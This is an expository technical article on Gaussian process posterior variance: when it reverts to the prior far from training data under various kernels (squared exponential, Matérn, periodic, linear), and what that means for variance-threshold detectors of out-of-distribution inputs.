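# Gaussian process variance far from training data, and its use for flagging unsafe inputs

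## Gaussian processes, kernels and posterior variance

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians use it to estimate an unknown function from limited observations. Each prediction has a variance, which measures how far the true value may plausibly lie from the predicted one. This variance is small near the observations and, on the usual account, returns to its value before data collection far from them. Machine-learning researchers have therefore proposed using high variance as a warning that a model in use has received an input unlike anything in its training data.

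*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model trained to recognise certain types of skin lesion. Once a clinic adopts the model, it may receive a picture of some other skin condition, or of skin with no lesion. An ordinary classifier will still return one of the lesion types it was trained on. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution (OOD) because it comes from a different distribution than the training data.

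Language models raise the same problem. *SIKA-GP* (2026) describes a Gaussian process placed on top of the features that a transformer computes for a user's request. The system is trained on 150 kinds of request and uses the Gaussian process's uncertainty to detect requests that belong to none of them. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) reports a test of how well an uncertainty method attached to the internal activations of the language model LLaMA-3.2-3B distinguishes Wikipedia text, on which the method was fitted, from general web text.

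### The prior

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of their standard textbook, define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. For an unknown function f, the random variables are the values f(x), one for each possible input x. The function's values at any three inputs, or any thousand, therefore follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution.

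Two ingredients fix the whole distribution. One is a mean function, which most authors set to zero. The other is the kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). With both arguments set to the same input the kernel gives k(x, x), the prior variance: the variance of the function's value at x before any data. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, also called the RBF kernel,

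k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²).

Here σ² is the prior variance and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how far apart two inputs must be before their function values are nearly uncorrelated. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. This kernel is stationary, meaning it depends only on the difference x − x′, so the prior variance is the same everywhere. Other kernels, such as the Matérn family and the kernels of infinitely wide neural networks, encode other assumptions. *Correspondence of NNGP Kernel and the Matérn Kernel* (Muyskens, Priest and colleagues, 2024) compares these two.

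### The posterior

Now suppose that n training examples arrive. Each label is the function's value plus some noise, yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where the noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance s². The labels and the unknown value f(x\*) at a new input x\* are then jointly Gaussian, and the standard rule for conditioning one part of a Gaussian on another gives the posterior distribution of f(x\*) exactly. With a prior mean of zero, it is a Gaussian with

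posterior mean = k\*ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

posterior variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k\*.

The first term of the variance, k(x\*, x\*), is the prior variance at the new input. The subtracted term is how much the data reduce it, and is never negative. The new input appears in that term only through the vector k\*, which holds the n covariances between f(x\*) and the function's values at the training inputs. For a fixed training set, if all the entries of k\* are close to zero, the data reduce the variance very little.

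The matrix K holds the covariances between the training inputs, and s²I adds the noise variance to its diagonal. Because the formula uses the inverse of this sum, noisy or redundant labels reduce the posterior variance less. For example, with a squared exponential kernel, σ² = 1 and s² = 0.1, one training point one length scale from x\* reduces the posterior variance at x\* from 1 to 0.666. A second label at the same training input reduces it only to 0.650. If the second point is instead one length scale from x\* on the opposite side, the variance falls to 0.404.

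The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the usual account from these terms. Because kernels typically decrease with distance, the entries of k\* shrink away from the training data, and the variance grows toward k(x\*, x\*). Not all kernels decrease with distance, so this behaviour depends on the kernel the modeller picked, and the conditioning rule does not guarantee it.

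The exact calculation is slow on large datasets because its running time grows with the cube of the number of training examples. In one of their examples, a robot arm with 44,484 training cases, Rasmussen and Williams instead used an approximation built on a subset of 4,096. Most systems that attach a Gaussian process to a large neural network also use approximations, so the variance they compute may differ from the exact value.

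### What the labels do and do not affect

With the kernel and noise level held fixed, the posterior mean depends on the vector of labels y, but the posterior variance depends on the data only through the locations of the training inputs. Randomly shuffling the labels among those inputs would make the predictions worthless but leave the variance unchanged at every point. Garnett (2023), in *Gaussian Processes*, a chapter of a textbook on Bayesian optimisation, notes that a surprising measurement moves the posterior mean further than an expected one, but both shrink the standard deviation by the same factor. A low variance therefore indicates good coverage by the training inputs under the assumed kernel, but it is not evidence that the kernel is right.

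Labels do get in by a side door. In practice σ², ℓ and s² are unknown, and practitioners commonly choose them by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the observed labels:

log p(y | X) = −½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + s²I| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term favours settings that make the labels unsurprising, and the second penalises settings flexible enough to fit almost any labels. These parameters are called hyperparameters. Once they have been fitted, two training sets with the same inputs but different labels can produce different variances.

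The length scale can have a large effect. Rasmussen and Williams drew data from a Gaussian process with length scale 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length scale at wrong values and refitted the other hyperparameters. With the length scale at 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005, and the error bars widened rapidly away from the data points. At 3, the noise rose to 0.89, and the fit was a slowly changing function with most of the variation in the labels left as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings in this one-dimensional case. But the choice of length scale is very important for an alarm, because it determines which inputs count as far away.

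### One training point

A single training example makes the whole mechanism visible. Let the prior variance be 1 at both inputs, let ρ be the prior correlation between f(x\*) and the function's value at the training input, and let the label y carry noise of variance s². Then y has variance 1 + s², and its covariance with f(x\*) is ρ. Suppose one predicts f(x\*) by some multiple b of the label. The error f(x\*) − by has variance

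1 − 2bρ + b²(1 + s²),

which is smallest at b = ρ/(1 + s²). Substituting this value gives the posterior variance:

**1 − ρ²/(1 + s²).**

The general formula gives the same result when K and k\* are the scalars 1 and ρ. The values below are for the squared exponential kernel with s² = 0.1.

| Distance from the training point, in length scales | Correlation ρ | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.091 |
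| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.666 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.983 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

The reduction in variance depends on the square of the correlation, so moderate correlations reduce it only a little. Even without noise, a correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance. More labels at the same input also help little, because averaging n labels only divides the noise variance by n. The variance at x\* becomes 1 − ρ²/(1 + s²/n), which cannot fall below 1 − ρ² for any n. A million labels one length scale away from x\* would lower its variance from 0.666 to 0.632.

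Adding data never raises the posterior variance. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, use this fact to turn the one-point formula into an upper bound for training sets of any size. The variance given the full training set is at most the variance given the nearest training input alone. The nearest input gives no matching lower bound, because several training inputs in different directions can together reduce the variance far more than any one of them, as in the example with two points on opposite sides of x\*.

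### Uncertainty about the function and noise in the labels

The posterior variance describes uncertainty about f(x\*), the underlying value. A new noisy label at the same input has a larger variance, equal to the posterior variance plus s². The posterior variance is epistemic uncertainty, which more information could remove, while s² is aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance in the outcome itself. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary would settle the second question, while nothing available before the toss would settle the first.

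In GP regression, the noise variance s² measures aleatoric uncertainty and the posterior variance of f measures epistemic uncertainty. Only the posterior variance helps to spot unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, therefore score inputs by the standard deviation of f rather than the entropy of the predicted label, which is also high for a familiar but ambiguous input such as a blurred photograph.

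The split depends on the fitted hyperparameters. Rasmussen and Williams show by refitting that the same scatter in the labels can count as noise under one length scale and as real variation in the function under another. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object to the vocabulary more broadly. Researchers have used "epistemic" for quantities based on densities, information and variances, which need not agree. Bickford Smith and colleagues count the widespread claim that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data among the resulting confusions.

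D'Angelo and Henning describe a thought experiment in which a model allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. A modest amount of data near one spot is enough to rule out h. The model then has no epistemic uncertainty anywhere, even at inputs wholly unlike the data. Whether uncertainty rises with distance from the data depends on how many different ways the prior allows functions to continue beyond it, and for a Gaussian process the kernel determines this.

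### From a score to a detector

An operator picks a threshold in advance and flags each incoming input whose posterior variance exceeds it.

Butler, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores*, built a detector of this sort. Their score is the share of the prior variance that the data have removed, which equals 1 minus the ratio of posterior to prior variance at the same input. They label inputs with a low score "unknown". In a simulated test, they trained a GP on 50 points between 0 and 1 and used it to find anomalous labels among 1,000 test points, some of them beyond 1. When they set aside the inputs with low scores, accuracy on the remaining inputs was considerably higher. They left open how to choose the threshold.

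The bound from the nearest training point limits which inputs a variance threshold can flag. With the squared exponential kernel, unit prior variance and s² = 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 on the posterior variance can never flag an input within about 0.77 length scales of a training input, even if something else is wrong with that input.

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. If OOD inputs count as the positive class, the true positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that raise the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that do. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers use the opposite convention, so published false positive rates are not always comparable. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and the area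 under it, the AUROC, summarises the detector in one number. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) describes the AUROC as the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

Because the AUROC averages over thresholds, it can hide how a detector performs at the one threshold an operator uses. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector that relies on a classifier's highest class probability, with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Its AUROC was 0.99 against Tiny ImageNet, a collection of other photographs. Against pictures of house numbers it was 0.90, which many would call good. When they set the threshold so that 5% of CIFAR-10 images raised a false alarm, the detector missed 4% of the Tiny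 ImageNet pictures and 51% of the house numbers.

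## What it means for the variance to revert to the prior

A variance threshold can flag unsafe inputs only if the variance rises far from the training data. The usual claim is that the variance "reverts to the prior" there. That phrase needs an exact definition, because a variance can be large, or grow without limit, without reverting to the prior.

### The definition

The variance ratio at an input x\* is the posterior variance divided by the prior variance there, and it lies between 0 and 1. A Gaussian process reverts to the prior if, for any fixed training set, this ratio tends to 1 as the distance d from x\* to the nearest training input grows. That is, for every ε > 0 there is a distance beyond which the ratio always exceeds 1 − ε.

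One minus the variance ratio equals the largest squared correlation, under the prior, that any weighted sum of the labels can have with f(x\*). Reversion therefore means that, far enough from the training data, no weighted sum of the labels helps to predict the function.

Under the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, the posterior variance can grow without reverting to the prior. The kernel's random functions are straight lines through the origin with an unknown slope. One training point at x = 1 with noise variance s² = 0.1 leaves a posterior variance of x\*²/11, which is 9.1 at x\* = 10 and 909 at x\* = 100. The prior variance is x\*², so the posterior variance remains 1/11 of the prior however far x\* is from the training point.

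Posterior variance can also shrink far from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning examine a network whose hidden units each respond only near some centre, with the centres scattered around the origin. Few centres lie far out, so the prior variance falls with distance. If the network has no constant bias term, then in the infinite-width limit the ratio of posterior to prior variance tends to 1 as inputs move away from the origin, while the posterior variance tends to 0. An alarm based on posterior variance would then rank the most remote inputs as the most familiar. The posterior variance and the ratio are guaranteed to rank inputs in the same order only when the prior variance is constant.

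High predictive entropy differs from reversion to the prior because entropy also includes the noise in the labels. If the noise variance s² is large, the entropy is high even at the training inputs.

### A bound on the reduction

For many common kernels, reversion follows from a short proof. Suppose the kernel is ρ(r), a function of the distance r between two inputs only, with ρ(0) = 1 and ρ decreasing to zero. Let n be the number of training points and λmin the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix K of covariances between them. Then

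**1 − variance ratio ≤ n·ρ(d)² / (λmin + s²).**

The prior variance is 1, so the left-hand side is simply the term that the data subtract from it, k\*ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k\*.

The first step bounds the effect of the inverse matrix. Adding s² to the diagonal of K adds s² to each eigenvalue, and inverting the matrix inverts the eigenvalues, so the largest eigenvalue of the inverse is 1/(λmin + s²), where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of K. The quadratic form of a symmetric matrix is at most its largest eigenvalue times the squared length of the vector, so the reduction in variance is at most |k\*|²/(λmin + s²).

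The second step bounds the length of k\*. Every training input is at least d away from x\*, and ρ decreases with distance, so each of the n entries of k\* is at most ρ(d). Their squares sum to at most n·ρ(d)², which gives the bound. As x\* moves away from a fixed training set, n, λmin and s² stay the same and ρ(d) goes to zero, so the ratio goes to 1.

Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024) prove the noise-free version of the variance bound for the squared exponential kernel in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*. They follow an approach from *Exploiting Variance Reduction Potential in Local Gaussian Process Search* (Sung, Gramacy and Haaland, 2016). They also derive a distance beyond which their image detector must raise an alarm, but this derivation has a sign error. One symptom is that the required distance gets shorter as the operator raises the alarm threshold,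 when it should get longer. The variance bound does not depend on this derivation.

With one training point the bound is exact. With more it can be very loose, because it treats all n points as if they were as close as the nearest one. It also assumes that k\* lies along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. This is rarely true far from the data, because the entries of that eigenvector usually alternate in sign, while those of k\* vary smoothly.

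The second reason matters most when training points cluster. Suppose two noise-free training points are 0.01 length scales apart and a test input is three length scales from the nearer one. With the squared exponential kernel, λmin is about 0.00005 and the bound is 4.9, which is useless because the reduction cannot exceed 1. The true reduction is 0.0012. Chen and colleagues infer from their theorem that when training data are clustered, a test input must lie much farther away before the detector flags it. Clustering does increase the distance at which the bound becomes small, but it may hardly change the variance itself.

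Noise makes the bound much more useful, because λmin + s² is at least s². For the squared exponential kernel with s² = 0.1 and 1,000 training points in any arrangement, the bound guarantees a ratio above 0.99 beyond 3.7 length scales from the nearest training point. With a million points, that distance increases only to 4.6 length scales.

### Dense data and very smooth kernels

In the definition, the training set stays fixed while the test input moves away. Fixing the test input and adding data can give a very different result. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, placed a grid of noise-free training points on the square [1, 2]² and computed the variance over the larger square [−2, 2]², with a length scale of 2. With two Matérn kernels, the variance rose quickly outside the sampled region. With the squared exponential (Gaussian) kernel, it was essentially zero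 throughout [0, 1]², which contained no data except at the corner (1, 1).

When a kernel assumes analytic functions, their values near any one point determine them everywhere. The variance therefore tends to zero across the whole domain as noise-free data fill a small region. Re-estimating the length scale as the data arrive does not prevent this.

In one dimension, the limiting case of a very tight cluster has an exact answer. With length scale 1, the squared exponential kernel expands as

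k(x, x′) = e^(−x²/2) e^(−x′²/2) Σⱼ (xx′)ʲ/j!,

so a random function is e^(−x²/2) Σⱼ ξⱼxʲ/√(j!), where the ξⱼ are independent standard Gaussians. If n noise-free training points move together at zero, they fix the function's value and its first n − 1 derivatives there, and hence the first n of the ξⱼ. The variance left at distance r is

e^(−r²) Σ_(j≥n) r^(2j)/j!,

which is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean r² is at least n. Three length scales away, the variance ratio is 0.9999 with one point, 0.945 with five, 0.41 with ten and 0.001 with twenty. The process still reverts for every fixed n, but the distance it needs grows roughly as √n.

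Realistic noise largely prevents this in small datasets. With s² = 0.1, the bound guarantees a ratio of at least 0.975 at three length scales from any twenty training points. But repeated labels average the noise away, so enough data in one region will eventually bring the far variance down. According to Karvonen and Oates, the GP packages GPy and GPyTorch by default add only 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, respectively, to the diagonal of K to keep the calculation stable. With so little noise, the bound gives no useful guarantee at three length scales.

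### Kernels that do not revert

The proof assumes that the kernel has a constant prior variance and a correlation that falls to zero. Many reasonable kernels lack one or both of these properties.

A stationary kernel does not guarantee that the variance reverts to the prior far from the training data. The periodic exp-sine-squared kernel, exp(−2 sin²(πr/p)/ℓ²), is stationary and has constant prior variance, but its correlation returns to 1 at every multiple of the period p. A training point therefore reduces the variance a million periods away as much as it does at its own location.

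Suppose the kernel has a constant term, so that it is b + ρ(r). The function is then an unknown constant with prior variance b, plus a part with prior variance 1 that varies from place to place. Data anywhere help to estimate the constant, which reduces the variance everywhere. Far from the data, the posterior variance tends to 1 plus the remaining variance of the constant, while the prior variance is 1 + b. With b = 1 and one training point with s² = 0.1, the ratio of posterior to prior variance tends to 0.76. As more data pin down the constant, this limit falls towards 0.5, or towards 0.1 if b = 9. An alarm set at a ratio of 0.6 could then miss inputs however far they are from the data, even though the varying part is completely unknown there.

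With the linear kernel xᵀx′ in several dimensions, the ratio depends on the direction of x\* but not on its length. If all the training inputs lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, every nonzero input on that axis has the same ratio, however far it is from the data. Every nonzero input on the vertical axis has a ratio of 1, even if it is right next to the data.

The variance also does not revert to the prior with the kernel of an infinitely wide network with ReLU activations, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

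### Gaps between clusters

An unfamiliar input may also lie in a gap between two groups of training data. The limit in the definition does not apply there, because no point in the gap is farther from the nearest data than half the gap's width. The bound still applies because it requires only d.

In the earlier example, the training points on opposite sides of x\* were two length scales apart, and the ratio at the midpoint was 0.40. With the same squared exponential kernel and s² = 0.1, the midpoint ratio is 0.81 when the points are three length scales apart and 0.97 when they are four apart. Because the points on both sides reduce the variance, an input in a gap is harder to detect than one beyond the edge of the data at the same distance from the nearest training point.

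D'Angelo and Henning tested gaps in the training data with 50 inputs drawn from two concentric rings, with radii from 3 to 4 and from 8 to 9. A squared exponential kernel with length scale 1 gave high uncertainty both in the central hole and between the rings. Both gaps are several length scales wide. With a much longer length scale, the same kernel would interpolate across them, and the uncertainty would largely disappear.

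### Variance as a measure of data density

If the variance is low near data and high elsewhere, it is natural to read it as an inverted map of where the data lie. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, proposed this reading, and D'Angelo and Henning developed it. They write the posterior variance as

k(x\*, x\*) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x\*) k(x\*, xᵢ),

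where the weights βᵢ(x\*) are the entries of (K + s²I)⁻¹k\*. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each data point and adds the bumps up to estimate the density p(x). With a squared exponential kernel the first term is constant. Loosely, then, the variance is a constant minus the data density.

The comparison with a density estimate is a helpful intuition for why this kernel suits OOD detection, but it is not accurate as a formula. A density estimate gives every bump the same positive weight, whereas the weights here depend on the test input and all the training inputs together. D'Angelo and Henning state that these weights are never negative, but a small example contradicts this. With noise-free training points at 1 and 2, a test input at 0, and a length scale of 1, the weights are 0.83 and −0.37.

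The weight on f(2) is negative because the model predicts f(0) by extrapolating the trend from f(2) to f(1), so a higher value at 2 lowers the prediction at 0. Adding the point at 2 still reduces the variance at 0, from 0.632 with the point at 1 alone to 0.547 with both.

Even with negative weights, new data never raise the variance. Sung and colleagues show that each new noise-free training point lowers it by

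(covariance between the new value and f(x\*), given the earlier data)² / (variance of the new value, given the earlier data).

In the example, the covariance is −0.233 and the variance of the new value is 0.632, so the reduction is (−0.233)²/0.632, or about 0.086. Because the covariance is squared, its sign doesn't affect the reduction.

Because these covariances depend on the points already in the training set, the closest points are not always the most useful. *Speeding up neighborhood search in local Gaussian process prediction*, a 2014 paper, describes a procedure that picks 50 training points from a grid of 40,401, each time taking the one that most reduces the variance at a chosen location. It had selected a distant point by the tenth pick but left some near neighbours until the end. Near neighbours largely duplicate one another, which a density estimate does not take into account.

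Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, derive a more exact relation. They study the leverage score, a standard measure of an observation's influence on a fitted model. Calculated from the training inputs with regularisation s²/n, it equals the posterior variance multiplied by n/s². For a class of kernels with finite smoothness, they prove that where there are data the score is proportional, in the limit of weak regularisation, to

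p(x)^(q/(2t) − 1),

where q is the number of input dimensions and t > q/2 is the order of derivatives that the kernel's function space controls. The exponent is negative, so this is a decreasing power of the density and not a constant minus the density. With q = 1 and t = 1, quadrupling the density halves the variance. The theorem concerns the true density, so for a finite training set it is only a guide.

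The variance depends on distance from the data, so it distinguishes an input one length scale beyond the data from one ten length scales beyond, even where the density is zero at both and cannot rank them. A second theorem by Pauwels and colleagues implies that, for kernels such as the Matérn family, the corresponding variance at a fixed point outside the data region stays above some positive level as regularisation weakens. The theorem's conditions exclude the squared exponential kernel, which fits with what Karvonen and Oates found.

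### Good generalisation can remove far-field uncertainty

A kernel is not necessarily flawed if its variance fails to revert to the prior. In D'Angelo and Henning's thought experiment with only two possible functions, a little data identifies the right one and removes the uncertainty everywhere. A Gaussian process with a linear kernel behaves similarly. With 100 training points at x = 1 and s² = 0.1, the variance ratio is 0.001 at every input other than zero, because the slope is the only unknown. This confidence is justified if the function is a line through the origin.

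Their second example compares two kernels on the same data, 35 noisy observations of a sine wave at inputs between 0 and 12.5, or about two full periods. Outside this range, uncertainty rose with the squared exponential kernel but not with the exp-sine-squared kernel, which assumes that the function repeats. The exp-sine-squared kernel nevertheless predicted better, with a mean squared error of 0.014 on held-out data against 0.029, although the spread across runs was large. Its log marginal likelihood was also higher, at −23.5 against −27.6, so it gave the observed labels a probability density about 58 times as high.

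A practitioner who chose between the kernels by marginal likelihood, the standard method, would therefore pick the one whose variance fails to flag unsafe inputs. D'Angelo and Henning argue that this conflict is general. Prior knowledge improves generalisation by ruling functions out, whereas high uncertainty far from the data requires many functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere. They support this with a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee on a model's error on new data that combines its training error with a penalty for how far the posterior moves from the prior. The posterior needs to move less when the prior is already concentrated on suitable functions, and the periodic kernel had the better bound.

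The conflict is more serious if the pattern does not continue. If the function is periodic everywhere, the low variance at x = 1,000 is correct, and an alarm there would only mark the input as unusual. If the pattern breaks down at x = 20, the model's predictions beyond that point will be wrong despite their low variance, and the training data could not have revealed the change.

A modeller can compromise by multiplying the periodic kernel by a squared exponential kernel with a long length scale L. The correlation between repeats then fades over distances of order L, and the process reverts to the prior. The model can still extrapolate the pattern for a few periods, but the modeller has to choose L, and two periods of data contain little evidence about how long the pattern will last.

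## How smoothness and length scale shape the return under Matérn kernels

A modeller who wants the variance to revert to the prior needs a kernel whose correlation falls to zero, and must then decide how quickly it should fall. Matérn kernels have the same length scale ℓ as the squared exponential kernel and a second parameter, the smoothness ν, which sets how many derivatives the random functions have. With a prior variance of 1, the correlation between the function's values at two inputs a distance r apart is

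k(r) = [2^(1−ν) / Γ(ν)] · (√(2ν) r/ℓ)^ν · K_ν(√(2ν) r/ℓ).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and K_ν is a modified Bessel function of the second kind, which decays roughly exponentially. When ν is a whole number plus one half, the formula reduces to a polynomial times an exponential:

ν = 1/2: k(r) = exp(−r/ℓ)

ν = 3/2: k(r) = (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)

ν = 5/2: k(r) = (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ)

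As ν goes to infinity, k(r) approaches the squared exponential kernel, exp(−r²/2ℓ²). In *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) write that the most interesting values of ν for machine learning are probably 3/2 and 5/2.

Every Matérn kernel has a constant prior variance and a correlation that decreases to zero with distance. The proof of reversion therefore applies to all of them, and for a fixed training set the posterior variance always returns to the prior variance far from the data. Smoothness and length scale determine how far away that happens.

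### Smoothness and the tail

The smoothness of the functions depends on the shape of the kernel near r = 0. Over a short step h, a function's average slope has variance 2(1 − k(h))/h². With ν = 1/2, k(h) is about 1 − h/ℓ, so this variance is about 2/(hℓ) and grows without limit as h shrinks. The functions are continuous but too jagged to have a slope anywhere. With ν = 3/2, k(h) is about 1 − 3h²/(2ℓ²), and the variance approaches 3/ℓ² as h shrinks. The process has m derivatives, in the mean-square sense, if and only if ν > m, so ν = 3/2 gives one derivative and ν = 5/2 gives two. The squared exponential kernel gives infinitely many.

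The variance of the slope also determines how often a random function crosses its mean, which gives the length scale a concrete meaning. Rasmussen and Williams quote a formula for the average distance between upward crossings in one dimension, which is 3.6 length scales with ν = 3/2, 4.9 with ν = 5/2 and 6.3 with the squared exponential kernel. No such average exists with ν = 1/2, because a function that crosses its mean once crosses it infinitely often in the immediate neighbourhood.

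At large distances the correlation decays like r^(ν−1/2) exp(−√(2ν) r/ℓ). This tail is much heavier than that of the squared exponential kernel, which has r² in the exponent. Length scales from different papers are not always comparable, because many spatial statisticians use α = ℓ/√(2ν) in place of ℓ. For ν = 5/2, a range of α = 1 is a length scale of 2.24 in the notation used here.

### One training point

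For a single noise-free training point, the posterior variance is 1 − k(r)².

| Distance from the training point, in length scales | ν = 1/2 | ν = 3/2 | ν = 5/2 | Squared exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.9988 | 0.9992 | 0.9999 |

With smoother kernels, the variance stays lower near the training point and returns to its prior value faster beyond about two length scales. The curves for ν = 1/2 and the squared exponential kernel cross at exactly two length scales. An alarm threshold of 0.5 would flag inputs more than 0.35 length scales from the point with ν = 1/2, 0.62 with ν = 3/2, 0.70 with ν = 5/2 and 0.83 with the squared exponential kernel.

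The heavier tail has a larger effect when there are many training points, because many weak correlations can add up. With 1,000 training points in any arrangement and a noise variance of s² = 0.01, the general bound guarantees a variance within 1% of the prior beyond these distances from the nearest point:

| Training points | ν = 1/2 | ν = 3/2 | ν = 5/2 | Squared exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
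| 1,000 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

By this measure the squared exponential kernel looks like the best choice for an alarm. But the bound can be very loose.

### Data up to an edge

In one dimension, the variance at a distance r beyond an edge can be computed exactly when the function's value is known without noise at every input up to that edge. This variance is a lower bound for any training set on the same side of the edge, because removing data or adding noise cannot reduce it.

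With ν = 1/2, the variance at distance r beyond the edge of the data is 1 − exp(−2r/ℓ), the same as with a single noise-free point at the edge. The process is Markov, so once the value at the edge is known, earlier values don't help predict values beyond it.

With ν = 3/2 the data also determine the slope at the edge, and the value and slope together contain everything useful for prediction. Write u = √3 r/ℓ. The value at the edge has prior variance 1 and covariance (1 + u)e^(−u) with f(x\*). The slope has prior variance 3/ℓ², is uncorrelated with the value, and has covariance −k′(r) = (3r/ℓ²)e^(−u) with f(x\*). Each one reduces the variance by its squared covariance divided by its own variance, which gives (1 + u)²e^(−2u) for the value and u²e^(−2u) for the slope. The variance left is

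**1 − (1 + 2u + 2u²)e^(−2u).**

One length scale beyond the edge, knowledge of the slope lowers the variance from 0.77 to 0.67.

Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, treat a one-dimensional Matérn process as white noise passed through a filter. This representation gives the variance at x\* for any ν. The effect of noise at one input on the function a distance t later is proportional to t^(ν−1/2) exp(−√(2ν) t/ℓ). Complete data up to the edge determine all the noise before it, so only the noise between the edge and x\* remains unknown. Its share of the prior variance is the integral of the squared response from 0 to r, divided by the integral from 0 to infinity. For half-integer ν, this share equals the probability that a Poisson variable with mean 2√(2ν) r/ℓ is at least 2ν.

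| Distance beyond the edge, in length scales | ν = 1/2 | ν = 3/2 | ν = 5/2 | Squared exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0 |

Dense data thus reverse the ranking of kernels found with a single training point. With a smoother kernel, the data determine more derivatives at the edge, so the model can extrapolate farther with confidence. For large ν, the variance reaches half its prior value at about √(ν/2) length scales from the edge, which is five length scales when ν = 50. In the squared exponential limit, the variance never rises.

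For the commonly used Matérn kernels, this lower bound on the variance puts it within 1% of the prior beyond 2.3 length scales from the edge of the training data with ν = 1/2, 2.4 with ν = 3/2 and 2.6 with ν = 5/2, however many training points lie on the other side of that edge. The general bound gives distances that keep growing with the number of points only because it is loose.

### Why analytic functions remove the variance

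The squared exponential kernel fails here because its functions are analytic. Each equals its Taylor series, so exact data on any interval determine it everywhere.

In the 1999 book *Interpolation of Spatial Data*, the statistician Michael Stein objected that under the squared exponential kernel, someone who observed a process for a moment could predict its whole future perfectly. Stein considered such smoothness unrealistic for many physical processes and recommended the Matérn family instead. As Karvonen and Oates note, Stein admitted that such observations are rare in practice, since nobody has exact values on a continuous stretch.

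Karvonen and Oates therefore prove a version for finite data. If n noise-free training points lie anywhere in an interval of length L, the posterior variance throughout that interval is at most

2 (√2 L/ℓ)^(2n) / n!.

For an interval two length scales long, 30 points bring this limit below 0.00001, even if all 30 are at one end. The factorial eventually outgrows the power for any L, so more points can bring the limit just as low on a longer interval.

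Matérn kernels avoid this because their functions can change in one place without changing elsewhere. Vazquez and Bect (2009) give a short proof in *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*. If a test input keeps some minimum distance from all the training data, there is a smooth bump that is positive at the test input and zero at every training input. Given only zero labels, the model predicts zero everywhere and misses the bump, however much data lies outside it. The variance at an input can therefore tend to zero only if training points come arbitrarily close to it, which Vazquez and Bect call the no-empty-ball property. The squared exponential kernel lacks this property because its functions are analytic, and an analytic function that is zero on a whole region is zero everywhere, which rules out bumps.

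The argument also shows how much variance must remain. Each kernel has a norm, which measures how large and how rough a function is. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, explain that the noise-free posterior standard deviation at an input equals the largest error the model can make there on any function with a norm of 1. A bump of height 1 and norm N therefore guarantees a variance of at least 1/N². A bump confined to a narrower gap must be steeper, and under a Matérn kernel N² grows in proportion to δ^(−2ν) as the bump's width δ shrinks. This leads to the lower bound that Karvonen and Oates prove. If δ is the distance to the nearest training input and is at most 1, the variance is at least Cδ^(2ν), where the constant C does not depend on the noise level or on the number and arrangement of the training points.

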